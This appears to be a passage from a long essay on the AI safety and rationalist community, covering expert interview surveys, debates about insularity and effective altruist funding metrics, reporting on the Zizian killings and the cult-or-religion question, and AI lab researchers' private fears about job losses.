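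LessWrong users discussed the paper only briefly. Somebody posted the abstract and introduction, and one reader complained that the text came in large blocks and never seemed to reach its main point, though this appears in the third sentence of the abstract. The poster replied that it wasn't their paper, and the reader suggested some formatting. The reader also wondered what new information the paper would provide. That is a reasonable question for a regular LessWrong user, who already knows about the forums, the forecasts and the prizes, and would mainly learn how they look together to an outsider.

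The paper's review process raises a more serious objection. The editors of the First Monday issue had gathered work on power in AI that was struggling to get published. Earlier reviewers had called some of it too negative about the people it described or too ready to generalise, and one editor told Hendrix that they had therefore designed a "supportive" process in which contributors reviewed one another. Ahmed had noticed that people in AI safety build on the work of others who share their assumptions. Contributors who review one another's criticism of the industry risk doing the same, even if reviewers at computer science conferences may well have their own interests to protect.

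### Seventeen experts who disagree

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, found less agreement among AI safety experts than he had expected. McLean, a former physicist at the research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one and what the field had got wrong.

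| Topic | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| An AI with the wrong goals may take over | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Research on the inner workings of neural networks is especially promising | 6 | 2 |
| People should campaign for a pause in AI development | 1 | 3 |

The rows don't add up to 17 because not every subject came up in every conversation. When McLean reports that seven people held a view, he means at least seven held it and thought it worth mentioning.

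Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, argued that it was based on the assumption that AI systems would behave like literal-minded genies, whereas a language model usually does what a person meant by a short request. He thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because somebody had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and worried more that AI would concentrate wealth permanently in a few hands. Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks and courts once unreliable AI was running parts of them. The most common complaint, from nine of the 17, was that the field had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's.

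McLean chose his experts partly for their diversity of opinion, so their disagreement isn't surprising. Such a sample can show that disagreement exists, but it probably makes the field look more evenly divided than it is. On the other hand, nobody from MIRI was available, although several respondents criticised it, so the sample lacks some of the most pessimistic views in the field. Everyone he approached already took the possibility of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously.

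The interviews are evidence that people in AI safety do not all hold the same doctrine. They are less of a problem for Ahmed's argument, which is about shared practices. Turner and the experts who feared a takeover reached opposite conclusions, but they had read the same books and agreed that the takeover story was important enough to argue about.

### What a sample of 17 can rule out

It is tempting to read a study like McLean's for what nobody in it believed. Suppose a researcher picks 17 people at random from the whole field, asks each of them whether they hold some view, and hears no every time. If a share *p* of the field holds the view, the chance that one randomly chosen person does not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of the 17 does is (1 − *p*)^17. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least one time in twenty comes from setting that expression equal to 0.05:

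*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

If none of the 17 interviewees holds a view, up to about 16 per cent of the field could still hold it, at 95 per cent confidence. That is nearly 50 researchers in a field of 300. Seventeen interviews would miss a view held by 10 per cent of the field about one time in six. To lower the limit to 5 per cent, the researcher would have to interview 59 people and find that none of them held the view.

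Even this weak conclusion depends on random selection, which is rare in interviews of this kind. For example, half the field might work at one laboratory and half at another, where everyone thinks the managers are reckless. An interviewer starts with a friend at the first laboratory and asks each person to suggest the next. If people mostly suggest colleagues, the interviewer may finish 17 conversations without hearing the complaint. The formula would then give an upper limit of 16 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. More interviews wouldn't help unless someone recommended a person at the second laboratory.

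McLean describes his selection of interviewees as "pseudo-random", weighted towards variety, seniority and people he could easily track down, and he asks readers to take the results lightly. He also didn't raise every topic with every person, so any number of people could hold a view that his report doesn't mention. The report is better evidence that a view exists, since one person holding it is enough to show that.

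### Is the community insular?

Eight of McLean's 17 experts said that AI safety was too insular, as critics outside the field also say. Two of the eight thought their colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased algorithms. Two thought the field's computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Two others blamed jargon such as "p(doom)", which they thought put newcomers off and sounded cultish.

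Holly Elmore, one of McLean's respondents, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She remembered people in the field complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers had arrived and that it wasn't as fun as it used to be. She also said that longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions, "was developed basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause". She had wanted an ethnographer to examine claims about motives like this one. A historian could begin to test it by checking whether longtermism's main advocates were already committed to AI safety when they worked out the philosophy.

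Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thought the charge of insularity was hard to sustain. He pointed out that the community's members live in many countries and include law professors and professional AI developers. To support his claim that the community will last, he quoted Ahmed and her colleagues' observation that members had spread across industry, universities and policy organisations.

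Both sides describe the same dispersal, but it doesn't settle whether the community is insular. A group can have members in 20 countries and still be insular if they all read the same forums and hire one another. Frazier also counted people who had raised similar doubts about AI without calling themselves members, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and a community defined that loosely is bound to look diverse. Data on whom people work with and cite would be more informative. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly stayed within their own field, and that the connections between the two were fragile. McLean's experts therefore seem to be right, at least about the separation from AI ethics.

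Ahmed was more interested in when the boundary breaks. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that a non-expert might conclude that their views were the consensus. She and a colleague think this distorts the picture. But TIME was ranking influence, and a small group can be very influential. To show distortion, they would need to compare the lists with an independent measure of who has influenced AI.

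She openly regards much of the field's work as speculative and thinks it has drawn money and attention away from harms that AI already causes. This makes her favorable remarks about the people she met more persuasive. She told Overthink that most of those she had interviewed were "very earnest", and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Some wore the movement's merchandise while explaining that they only liked the community. The interviews were part of a newer study, in which she and her colleagues asked people who work on alignment what they do all day and how they know they are making progress. The findings were still preliminary when she spoke about the study at the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) in Santa Cruz.

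### Research outside the universities

Two more of the eight experts who complained of insularity wanted the field to have closer contact with academia. Much AI safety research appears only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. McLean's experts saw the appeal of sharing results quickly without adapting them to academic conventions. But they thought that posts were worse on average because fewer people had reviewed them, and that the field was missing talented researchers who never read those sites.

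Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a separate intellectual ecosystem built by people worried about existential risk from AI. Its writer argues that they escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Neuroscientists, psychologists and theorists at universities had laid the foundations of modern AI, and less than a decade ago a university laboratory could still train a language model with only a handful of specialised chips. Then the breakthroughs moved to companies, and researchers who wanted to study the most powerful systems had a practical reason to follow.

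The field recruits heavily on campuses, which makes its separation from academia somewhat odd. A student might discover AI safety through a group like Mukobi's at Stanford, then do most of their research at a company or nonprofit and publish it on a forum. Academics have been suspicious of the field in return, although more of their students now want to work in it.

A forum post may get expert criticism the same afternoon, while journal review can take months. However, the forum's critics are there because they already find the subject important, which may not be true of an academic reviewer. Reviewers who think the whole approach is misguided are often annoying and sometimes wrong, but they are also the most likely to notice an assumption everyone else in the discussion shares.

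### Self-taught experts and their numbers

Effective altruists are well educated, but the people who direct money to a cause often have no training in it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes an interviewee who gave examples: hedge-fund employees started GiveWell, which evaluates charities; philosophers started Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income; and Yudkowsky never finished high school. "So, everybody is self-taught", the interviewee said. The interviewee thought critics were right to mention this, but that members had largely made up for their lack of training.

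The three researchers had been working separately on tropical diseases, meat grown from cells and transhumanism (the idea that people should use technology to move beyond human limits). They combined their material to study how effective altruists decide what is worth funding. For AI safety, they could draw on 46 interviews that Taillandier had carried out in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021, and on 15 later ones. The earlier interviews were for a history of transhumanism, so they probably include more people interested in transhumanism than interviews for a study of AI safety would.

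They use the term "philanthropic metric work" for inventing, standardising and defending measures that make different kinds of good comparable. The movement's best-known measure scores a cause by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. A $1 million donation would increase the budget of a field that spends $10 million a year by 10 per cent, but the budget of a field that spends $1 billion by only 0.1 per cent. If a 1 per cent increase did the same amount of good in either field, the donation would do 100 times as much good in the smaller one.

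The study's main example from global health is an estimate by Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, of what the next dollar of research money would achieve against various tropical diseases. Health officials had coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish conditions such as leprosy from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which received much more attention. Dalton, who had no previous experience in the area, put all of them in one calculation, arguing that even the big three were underfunded. Taillandier and colleagues see this as a challenge to the specialists' right to define their own subject. It might equally be a sensible correction, since a category officials designed for fundraising isn't necessarily the best guide to where money does most good.

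The same logic brought money to AI safety when hardly anyone worked on it. Ahmed pointed out to Overthink that the field is no longer neglected. By the movement's own reasoning, each new grant lowers the value of the next unless the problem has become more important or easier to solve. Many in the field would say it has become more important.

Taillandier and colleagues asked people who made such calculations how far they trusted them, and they often had doubts. One interviewee described some of the very large expected values behind longtermist giving as "kind of like magic numbers". Another said that members had come to expect more uncertainty in their figures. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming pills, one of its favourite treatments, after errors emerged in the figures it had relied on. The researchers conclude that the movement is divided over what philanthropy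 should be. Some members imagine scattered donors betting on radical breakthroughs, while others want experts to measure steady progress and direct the money accordingly.

### Fieldwork still in progress

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral student in anthropology at Yale, has come closest to matching Diana Forsythe's long stay among AI researchers in the 1980s. In April 2024 the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology, approved a fieldwork grant for his project. In *Encoding the Future*, Kaplan (2024) proposed to study how Bay Area AI researchers think about two possible futures, one in which AI helps humanity flourish and one in which it destroys civilisation. He planned to trace these ideas in offices and in people's lives outside work, using participant observation, interviews and media analysis.

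Two years later he was writing up his dissertation. According to Social Media Collective's *Introducing our 2026 Interns!* (2026), he had spent time in a start-up that makes AI agents and in an AI safety laboratory, and was studying how people live and work with machines that they have built but struggle to understand. His profile at NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge describes the dissertation as a study of how these people use techniques from the human sciences and from the management of human workers to study and deploy AI systems. It also lists the National Science Foundation and the American Ethnological Society among his funders.

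Kaplan's research question seems to have changed during the project. The proposal was about imagined futures, while the later descriptions are about how people handle a puzzling machine day to day. Fieldwork often changes a plan, although Kaplan may simply have been emphasising different parts of one project for different readers. The newer question follows on from Forsythe's. The engineers she studied questioned human experts, while Kaplan's subjects assess a machine's knowledge and reliability with methods designed for people.

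Kaplan's publications so far concern blockchain and finance, so his argument about AI researchers can't be assessed until the dissertation or an article from it appears. His proposal gives some indication of his starting point, because it called generative AI harmful before he had done the fieldwork it proposed. He had also worked at an AI start-up before graduate school, which probably made it easier to gain access to one and perhaps harder to see its habits as strange.

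Sarah Paust, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, is closer to what Elmore had in mind. According to the UCLA Bedari Kindness Institute, her project examines how people become effective altruists and how the movement combines rationality with compassion. She planned to study the United States and the Netherlands, drawing on anthropologists' work on religious conversion. Conversion is a promising comparison because it draws attention to how a person's life changes along with their beliefs, but it could mislead if it made an ordinary change of mind seem religious. A researcher could guard against this by also interviewing people who read the same books and carried on as before. No results have appeared yet.

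### How the field receives such work

In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues asked researchers in AI safety and ethics about research that collects data directly from people, including interviews, experiments and fieldwork. They surveyed 93 researchers, 32 of them in technical areas, and interviewed 17. Most agreed that such research was valuable and that the field did too little of it. Respondents blamed a lack of time, money and participants, and some described pressure from supervisors and institutions. Technical researchers tended to value it less than the others and worked less often with people from other disciplines.

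The agreement is probably overstated. Most respondents came through a conference that brings the two fields together, they were unpaid, and people who find interviews pointless are unlikely to volunteer for one. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their interviews. The gap between technical researchers and the other respondents is more convincing, because the technical researchers who replied were probably friendlier to such methods than those who didn't.

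They mostly asked respondents about studies of AI's effects on its users. Some respondents thought interviews and mixed methods could explain how harm happens in a way that a benchmark score can't. A study of the researchers themselves is harder to welcome, because they would have to help someone who might conclude that their beliefs depended more on their friends than on the evidence.

Navaie (2026) proposes stricter research rules as another way to check the field's beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out a code of eight principles, covering matters such as independent checks, openness and the reporting of uncertainty, and includes a scoring guide for journals, funders and laboratories. The code would address part of what Ahmed described by making forum posts and company papers easier for strangers to check. It would do much less about who pays for the research,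 which questions those funders prefer and who gets invited to work on them.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to find out how far researchers already follow such principles. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie calculated that the true share of papers that do so could be as high as 27.8 per cent, and concluded that the practice cannot be common. The formula used for the 17 interviews gives a similar limit, about 26 per cent. That still allows for one paper in four, and the calculation again assumes a random sample. The measure is also a little unfair to new papers, because other scientists can seldom replicate a result before it is published. Navaie alone coded the ten papers, and a fuller study, with a second coder and at least 30 papers, was under way.

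## The Zizians and the question of cults and religion, 2025

Crime reporters had days to cover the story, while academics such as Kaplan could spend years studying the community. In January 2025 someone killed Curtis Lind, an 82-year-old landlord in California, and a few days later David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, died in a shoot-out beside a highway in Vermont. Police arrested two young computer scientists, one for each killing. Both had ties to a small group that had broken away from the rationalists. Outsiders called its members Zizians, after Ziz, the pen name of the blogger at its centre. By August a rationalist had investigated why the community kept producing such groups, and Cade Metz of The New York Times had described the whole movement as a religion.

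### Piecing together a group that wouldn't talk

Open Vallejo, a local newsroom in California, reported a connection between the two arrests. Al-Sibai's *Members of AI Fringe Group Arrested for Two Killings* relayed the story on the technology site Futurism and called the group "AI-enthusiastic". Andy Ngo, a right-wing writer openly hostile to the group, later wrote in The Post Millennial that its beliefs included "AI doomerism". Readers of the two articles would have formed opposite ideas of what the Zizians thought about AI.

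Evan Ratliff of Wired had already been following the group for years. Longreads recommended his investigation in *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) and called the subject an "explanatory minefield". Ratliff wrote that the story had come to seem like "some kind of basilisk". He was referring to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who did not do all they could to create it. In some versions, just learning about the idea puts a person at risk. Ratliff felt that anyone who examined the events was trapped in the group's world and had to use its terms.

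The break with the rationalists took several years. According to The Nation (2025), Ziz and a friend attended events at MIRI and CFAR, began to disagree with many mainstream rationalist positions, and often came across as belligerent. They appeared less often and talked online with people who were more sympathetic. Ziz promoted veganism, frugal living and, when she thought it necessary, violent escalation. She encouraged her followers to confront the rationalist community.

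The San Francisco Chronicle reported that in November 2019 four people used a box truck, a shuttle bus and a Toyota Prius to block the entrance and exit of a wooded retreat where CFAR was meeting, according to the LessWrong wiki page *Westminster Woods Protest*. A police spokeswoman confirmed the vehicles to the Chronicle. In *The Zizians*, a pseudonymous site that warned people about the group, Mojave counted five protesters in masks and black robes and described a SWAT team and a helicopter. Neither the site nor the wiki page is a good substitute for the police file, because Mojave wanted to alarm readers and the wiki page carries a warning that an AI wrote most of its text.

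Reporters also had the group's own writing. An old blog post is good evidence of what its author believed before anyone died, but it doesn't show who else accepted the argument or acted on it. Members had cut themselves off from former friends, and reporters had no defectors to interview.

News coverage then became part of the case. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report from February 2026, describes how police arrested Ziz and two others in western Maryland a year earlier. A landowner had found them living in trucks and called the police. A dispatcher told the state trooper about an Associated Press article on the six deaths, published the day before, and the trooper told the landowner to google "Zizians". The trooper testified that the coverage was one of his reasons for suspicion. After the arrests he wrote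 of ties to "the Zizians Cult", so journalists who cite the police for that description are partly citing other journalists.

### Six deaths and several unfinished cases

Prosecutors accuse people connected with the group of killing four people: Lind, Maland and a married couple in Pennsylvania. Most articles say the group is "linked to" six deaths, which sounds like six murders, but the other two people who died were members. One died during an earlier attack on Lind, in 2022, which he survived, and border agents shot the other in Vermont. Ngo puts the total at eight deaths.

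In California, two people face charges over the 2022 attack, and a third is charged with killing Lind, the main witness against the other two. By February 2026 the court had postponed the first trial several times. One defendant's lawyer said his client was not guilty and that the case had stopped for hearings on whether the client was fit to stand trial.

The Pennsylvania couple died on New Year's Eve 2022, and prosecutors didn't charge their daughter with murder until June 2026. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that the district attorney acknowledged having no "smoking gun". His evidence includes text messages, shell casings from the daughter's garden in Vermont that match those at the scene, and a recording, which investigators enhanced, of someone outside the house saying "Mom". He said she had accomplices but that he didn't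 know who they were. She says she is innocent.

The driver of the car in Vermont has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Prosecutors say she got out and fired without warning. Her lawyers dispute the official account of the events before the shooting. According to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the authorities had said agents stopped the car because a database wrongly listed her German companion's visa as expired. The defence says the agents already knew the visa was valid when they decided, more than half an hour into the stop, to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". Agents had earlier watched them buy a roll of aluminium foil that looked like a bolt cutter or a snow scraper. None of this shows who fired first. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that a hearing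 in September was the first in more than a year. The judge, worried about the slow exchange of evidence, set another for 23 November.

Even Ngo acknowledges that nobody has charged Ziz with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive. Ngo reports that Maryland suspended its own case against her in August 2026, and that her lawyer expected a sentence of 15 to 21 months if a jury convicted her, about as long as she had already spent in jail. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she took over her own defence in November.

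### An insider asks why

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan's August 2025 article in Asterisk magazine, tries to explain the Zizians by comparing them with other groups. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, as well as people who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included former partners of Brennan's and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Brennan discloses these ties and argues that they led people who are often hostile to outsiders to speak with unusual honesty.

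Brennan says the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The article focuses on the Zizians, Leverage Research, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader allegedly abused members. Brennan calls these groups "dysfunctional" to avoid an argument about what counts as a cult.

Part of the explanation is the promise that draws people in. Yudkowsky's early essays, the Sequences, imply that readers can learn to think better, solve their problems and help decide humanity's future. Brennan says this isn't true, and that some newcomers are disappointed to find ordinary people muddling through. They keep looking for an authority who will perfect them and give them a part in saving the world. Many are poor, ill or estranged from their families, and have nowhere else to go.

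Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs caused the harm, though people who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as secondary to threats, isolation and lack of sleep. Leverage had a theory of how all of a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and a technique called belief reporting, in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. A person who was briefly irritated might report not loving their partner and end the relationship. At Black Lotus, the leader taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. One former member considered this teaching worse than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again.

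### Decision theory and violence

Brennan's boldest claim is that the Zizians' violence came from an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Most people choose by comparing the likely effects of their actions. Yudkowsky and others developed theories in which you also consider how other people would predict your choice.

This can matter in cases of blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, and you would lose $5,000 if he carried out his threat. Once he has threatened you, paying is cheaper. But if he knows in advance that you never pay, he may leave you alone. Let *q* be the chance that he threatens you anyway and then carries out the threat. Refusing costs you $5,000 × *q* on average, against $1,000 for someone who always pays and always gets threatened, so refusing is better only if *q* is below one in five.

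In Brennan's account, the Zizians concluded that you should always escalate when threatened. That doesn't follow. Police officers don't consider a driver's decision theory before making a traffic stop, and they would keep stopping cars even if some drivers were sure to shoot. So *q* is close to one, and the person who escalates may well die. Rationalists who discussed the case have said that the group misunderstood the theory, and the arithmetic supports them on this point.

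People can still act on a mistaken argument, and Brennan points out that the Zizians had defended this one seriously and coherently for years before the violence. The man accused of killing Lind also seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, so she had little opportunity to control him in person. That is reasonable evidence against the idea that a leader gave orders, but weaker evidence that the theory caused the killings. If the charges are true, they also suggest ordinary motives, such as a quarrel with a landlord, a witness who was about to testify, or fear of arrest. Brennan treats the stabbing and the shoot-out as established facts, though no court has yet ruled on them, and admits that any claim about the group's internal life is speculative.

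### Why some groups stayed normal

The most useful question Brennan asked was what people did all day.

| Group | How members spent their time | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage's psychology groups | Debugging sessions of up to ten hours, then bodywork and occult rituals | Panic attacks, fear of demons, warring factions |
| Leverage's cryptocurrency group | Developing a currency called Reserve | More functional |
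| Black Lotus | Analysing people's hidden motives, and building a festival camp | Abuse and lasting distrust, though some have good memories too |
| Benton House, the first rationalist group house | Learning to program and drive, writing, playing games about probability | Basically functional |
| CFAR | Testing techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each | Never as bad as Leverage |
| Zizians | Arguing about decision theory, and trying to put half the brain to sleep at a time | Members linked to six deaths |

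Brennan concludes that groups stay healthy when they work on something outside themselves that can visibly succeed or fail, and go wrong when they spend hours discussing their own members' minds. One person remembered ten-hour arguments about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to betray one's comrades, while someone from the healthier groups recalled scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

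Benton House had several of the other supposed causes. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he believed the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He got his first programming job, and now donates to AI safety and global health. So idealism, shared housing and a vulnerable recruit aren't enough to ruin a group.

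Leverage offers a still better comparison, because its research groups had the same employer and much the same social life but did different work. Even so, the work may not explain why some groups were healthier than others. Leverage was reluctant to fire people and moved those who fit badly from group to group, so troubled members may have collected in some groups more than others. Groups also kept their research secret from one another, which prevented the healthier ones from noticing what was happening elsewhere. And a group whose members are already fighting will spend more time talking about its members, so long conversations could be a symptom of the trouble as well as a cause.

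Black Lotus doesn't fit the rule as neatly. Abuse happened there even though the group had a practical project and could easily see whether it had built the camp. One member who had been stuck in a dead-end job found he could run a team of a dozen people for sixteen hours a day. An interviewee said the camp was fine when its leader was away, which suggests that in this case the leader mattered more than the activity. When a follower objected to something the leader had done, he asked several others what they thought and sent those who agreed with him to talk to the objector. At Leverage, by contrast, interviewees blamed no single person.

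The article covers about six groups and proposes nearly as many causes, so it is easy to find a combination of causes that fits each group. Brennan also notes that an obsession with psychology is common in Bay Area groups that have nothing to do with rationalists, so it may help explain why a group goes wrong without explaining why rationalists would have more such groups than anyone else. The title implies that they do, but one interviewee doubted it and thought rationalist groups were only "more interestingly dysfunctional". The article can't settle this because Brennan has no count of the houses and projects that stayed ordinary.

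The practical advice is more convincing than the causal theory because most of it would be sensible under any of the explanations. Brennan tells members to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends outside the community, and to distrust long chains of abstract reasoning that end in hurting someone. Brennan also advises people with a friend in a troubled group to stay in touch without making the friend defend it. Leverage staff had to justify their employer so often at parties that they went to fewer of them, and they ended up with even fewer outside friends.

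### Metz on Lighthaven

In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 4 August 2025), Metz called Lighthaven a "temple" and described its stained glass, rose bushes and neoclassical statues. People gather there every Tuesday at 6:30 p.m. to read the Sequences, which he compared to Bible study. In December, hundreds of members celebrate the winter solstice with songs about technology and speeches about the end of humanity. Brennan was master of ceremonies at the most recent celebration and warned that if the community failed, all the children and everyone else would die.

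Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, refused to give the newspaper a tour. Metz relied on property records, a legal complaint and interviews. The records show a purchase price of $16.5 million. According to the complaint, the money came from Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and Bankman-Fried's share, which was used as a deposit, was later returned under a court settlement. These financial details are the article's best-supported findings, and they would be just as newsworthy if the buyers had held no unusual beliefs.

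Metz relied on outside experts for the religious interpretation. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, said that "religion is text and story and ritual" and thought all three applied. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who has written a book about technology as a religion, cited the billions of dollars involved and the effect on people's lives, and said the movement would not have to be much more "cult-y" to be a cult. He added that cultish religions often get people to ignore present problems and focus on a fantastical future.

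Money and influence don't make an organisation a cult, since oil companies have both and aren't cults. Epstein's second point is more serious, but it depends on the danger being fantastical, because people who prepare for a real flood also neglect other things.

### What a cult would have to be

Calling a group a cult explains something only if the word means more than a strange group that the speaker dislikes. A useful definition would be a group that controls its members' information, friendships and livelihood so tightly that they cannot safely disagree or leave. Such control would explain why people put up with harm and act against their own judgement, and the definition also suggests what to look for. One interviewee answered "You leave the house regularly" when Brennan asked how people could tell that their project wasn't a cult.

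Parts of Leverage and Black Lotus come close to this definition. The Zizians match it in their isolation, but the accused man who mostly just read the blog does not. The wider community matches it poorly. Its members argue in public about nearly everything, including whether AI will kill them, and they can simply stop reading LessWrong. Yudkowsky is the most obvious candidate for leader, but Brennan says he has stayed out of community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. A visitor to Lighthaven told Metz about a locked door with a sign reading "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office", which shows respect for him, and perhaps reverence, but not that he tells anyone what to do.

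Leaving is harder, however, for members who depend on the community for both home and work, as many of Leverage's staff did. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, depending largely on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. The same group may therefore be a cult for some members but not for others.

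The community's public self-criticism also counts against the cult label, though less than members might like. Eight months after hosting the solstice, Brennan published a study of the community's worst groups that used the word "cults", which a controlling organisation would be unlikely to welcome. But a community can discuss its failures at length and still repeat them, and Brennan's article appeared nearly four years after the long arguments about Leverage.

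### What a religion would have to be

The rationalists have a religion by Delio's definition, but a football club with a founding legend, songs and weekly matches might too. The definition still helps explain why people join and stay. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, discovered the community at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. She told Metz that a gay teenager in Kansas who got no support from religion might find acceptance there. Songs and weekly readings can hold such a group together with or without belief in the supernatural.

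There is less support for the stronger claim that members hold their beliefs about AI on faith, so that evidence can't change them. Yudkowsky reversed his own view of AI after founding MIRI, and the experts McLean interviewed disagreed about the danger. By Brennan's account, CFAR dropped techniques that didn't seem to help people. The belief in a coming catastrophe does resemble prophecy in one way, because only the catastrophe itself would confirm it. But members also make shorter-term predictions about what AI will be able to do, which outsiders can check.

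Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, makes a more careful comparison. She has collected tweets from people who say they were "blessed by the algorithm" after a lucky result on some platform, and argues that people who think of themselves as secular still use religious ideas to make sense of powerful machines. She has also compared Roko's basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because the possible reward is infinite. Both are arguments that people should change their lives because of an enormous reward or punishment they cannot verify.

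Metz described the basilisk as a "Rationalist belief", which probably overstates it. Most members who mention it treat it as a curiosity or an embarrassment, and Yudkowsky deleted the original post from LessWrong in 2010. The deletion is awkward for members who stress their openness, since he removed the post partly because he thought reading it might harm people.

Joseph's account of Lighthaven supports the religious reading better than the outside experts' comments do. She spent the summer of 2024 there on a training programme for AI safety researchers, many of whom later work at AI companies. She remembered the roses, the stone cherubs, and a mirror that reminded her of the novel she had read as a girl. "All of this feels mythic," she said, adding that even scientists who weren't rationalists found it compelling, as the Manhattan Project had been. Such a feeling can accompany technical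 work that succeeds, as it may well have for the physicists at Los Alamos.

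## What AI lab researchers say in private, 2025 and 2026

Many researchers who train at Lighthaven later join AI companies, which restrict what employees can say in public. Kevin Roose had interviewed Anthropic's staff with the company's cooperation. Jasmine Sun, an independent writer in San Francisco who calls her reporting an "anthropology of disruption", often went directly to employees, some of whom were already her friends. In private, most of the AI researchers she interviewed expected huge numbers of people to lose their jobs to AI, and they didn't know what those people should do.

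### An hour off the record

Sun studied sociology at Stanford and worked at the newsletter company Substack for four years before leaving in 2025 to write. She publishes her own newsletter and contributes to The Atlantic and The New York Times. Jackson Dahl writes in *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist* that she finds it absurd that so few journalists live in San Francisco. She thinks a writer who goes to happy hours there can tell that a subject is attracting interest before an editor in New York can.

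In June 2026 she told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she had been interviewing researchers from the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, as a personal project. She spoke to friends, acquaintances and strangers for an hour at a time. She asked how they thought AI would change the world, and what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, isn't a brilliant coder and doesn't think much about AI.

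Sun's question is clever because researchers have to imagine a particular labour market to advise a teenager, whereas they can talk about abundance at length without saying who gets it. They also can't recommend their own career, because the question excludes brilliant coders.

All these interviews were off the record, but Sun summarizes the answers in general terms without naming anyone, which is closer to the Chatham House Rule. She has also repeated remarks from other conversations almost word for word, describing the speakers as "Chatham House or off-the-record contacts", so readers can't tell which terms applied to which remark.

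Sun's published articles involve more conventional reporting. According to Dahl, she does about 25 interviews before forming a strong opinion and tells each source that she isn't fishing for a quote. Her longest investigation of the subject appeared in The New York Times on 30 April 2026. It took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews, she wrote in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026). Spencer Kaplan's fieldwork should show more of what researchers do at work, which Sun mostly learns about from talking to them, but she talks to people at many more companies.

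### No advice for a 17-year-old

Most of the researchers told Sun they had no idea what to say to the teenager. They thought few jobs would be left and that young people were caught in a painful transition. Libertarians, leftists and apolitical people all gave this answer. They disagreed about the long run, but the great majority of people she knows in the industry expected mass job losses within a few years.

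She found the same gloom among founders and investors for the Times essay, which other sites have reposted as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026). She wrote that people in tech were much more worried in private, and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Fear of their employers is the obvious explanation, but people also adjust what they say to friends at parties, and in some San Francisco circles it may be more respectable to worry about the unemployed than to look forward to getting rich.

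Some of what Sun heard was too specific to be posturing. One contact said that chief executives were already replacing workers with AI and had started with overseas contractors, because laying them off would cause less of a backlash. None of the executives would say so publicly. The story is second-hand, and Sun did not name the companies when she told it in an interview.

In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Sun told the political scientist Rory Truex that AI researchers know a great deal about what the models can do and much less about what an accountant or a nurse does all day. She thinks people in the industry are sincere but generalise too readily from programming. Programming is unusually easy to automate because models can train on plenty of public code, most of what a programmer needs to know is already in the computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs.

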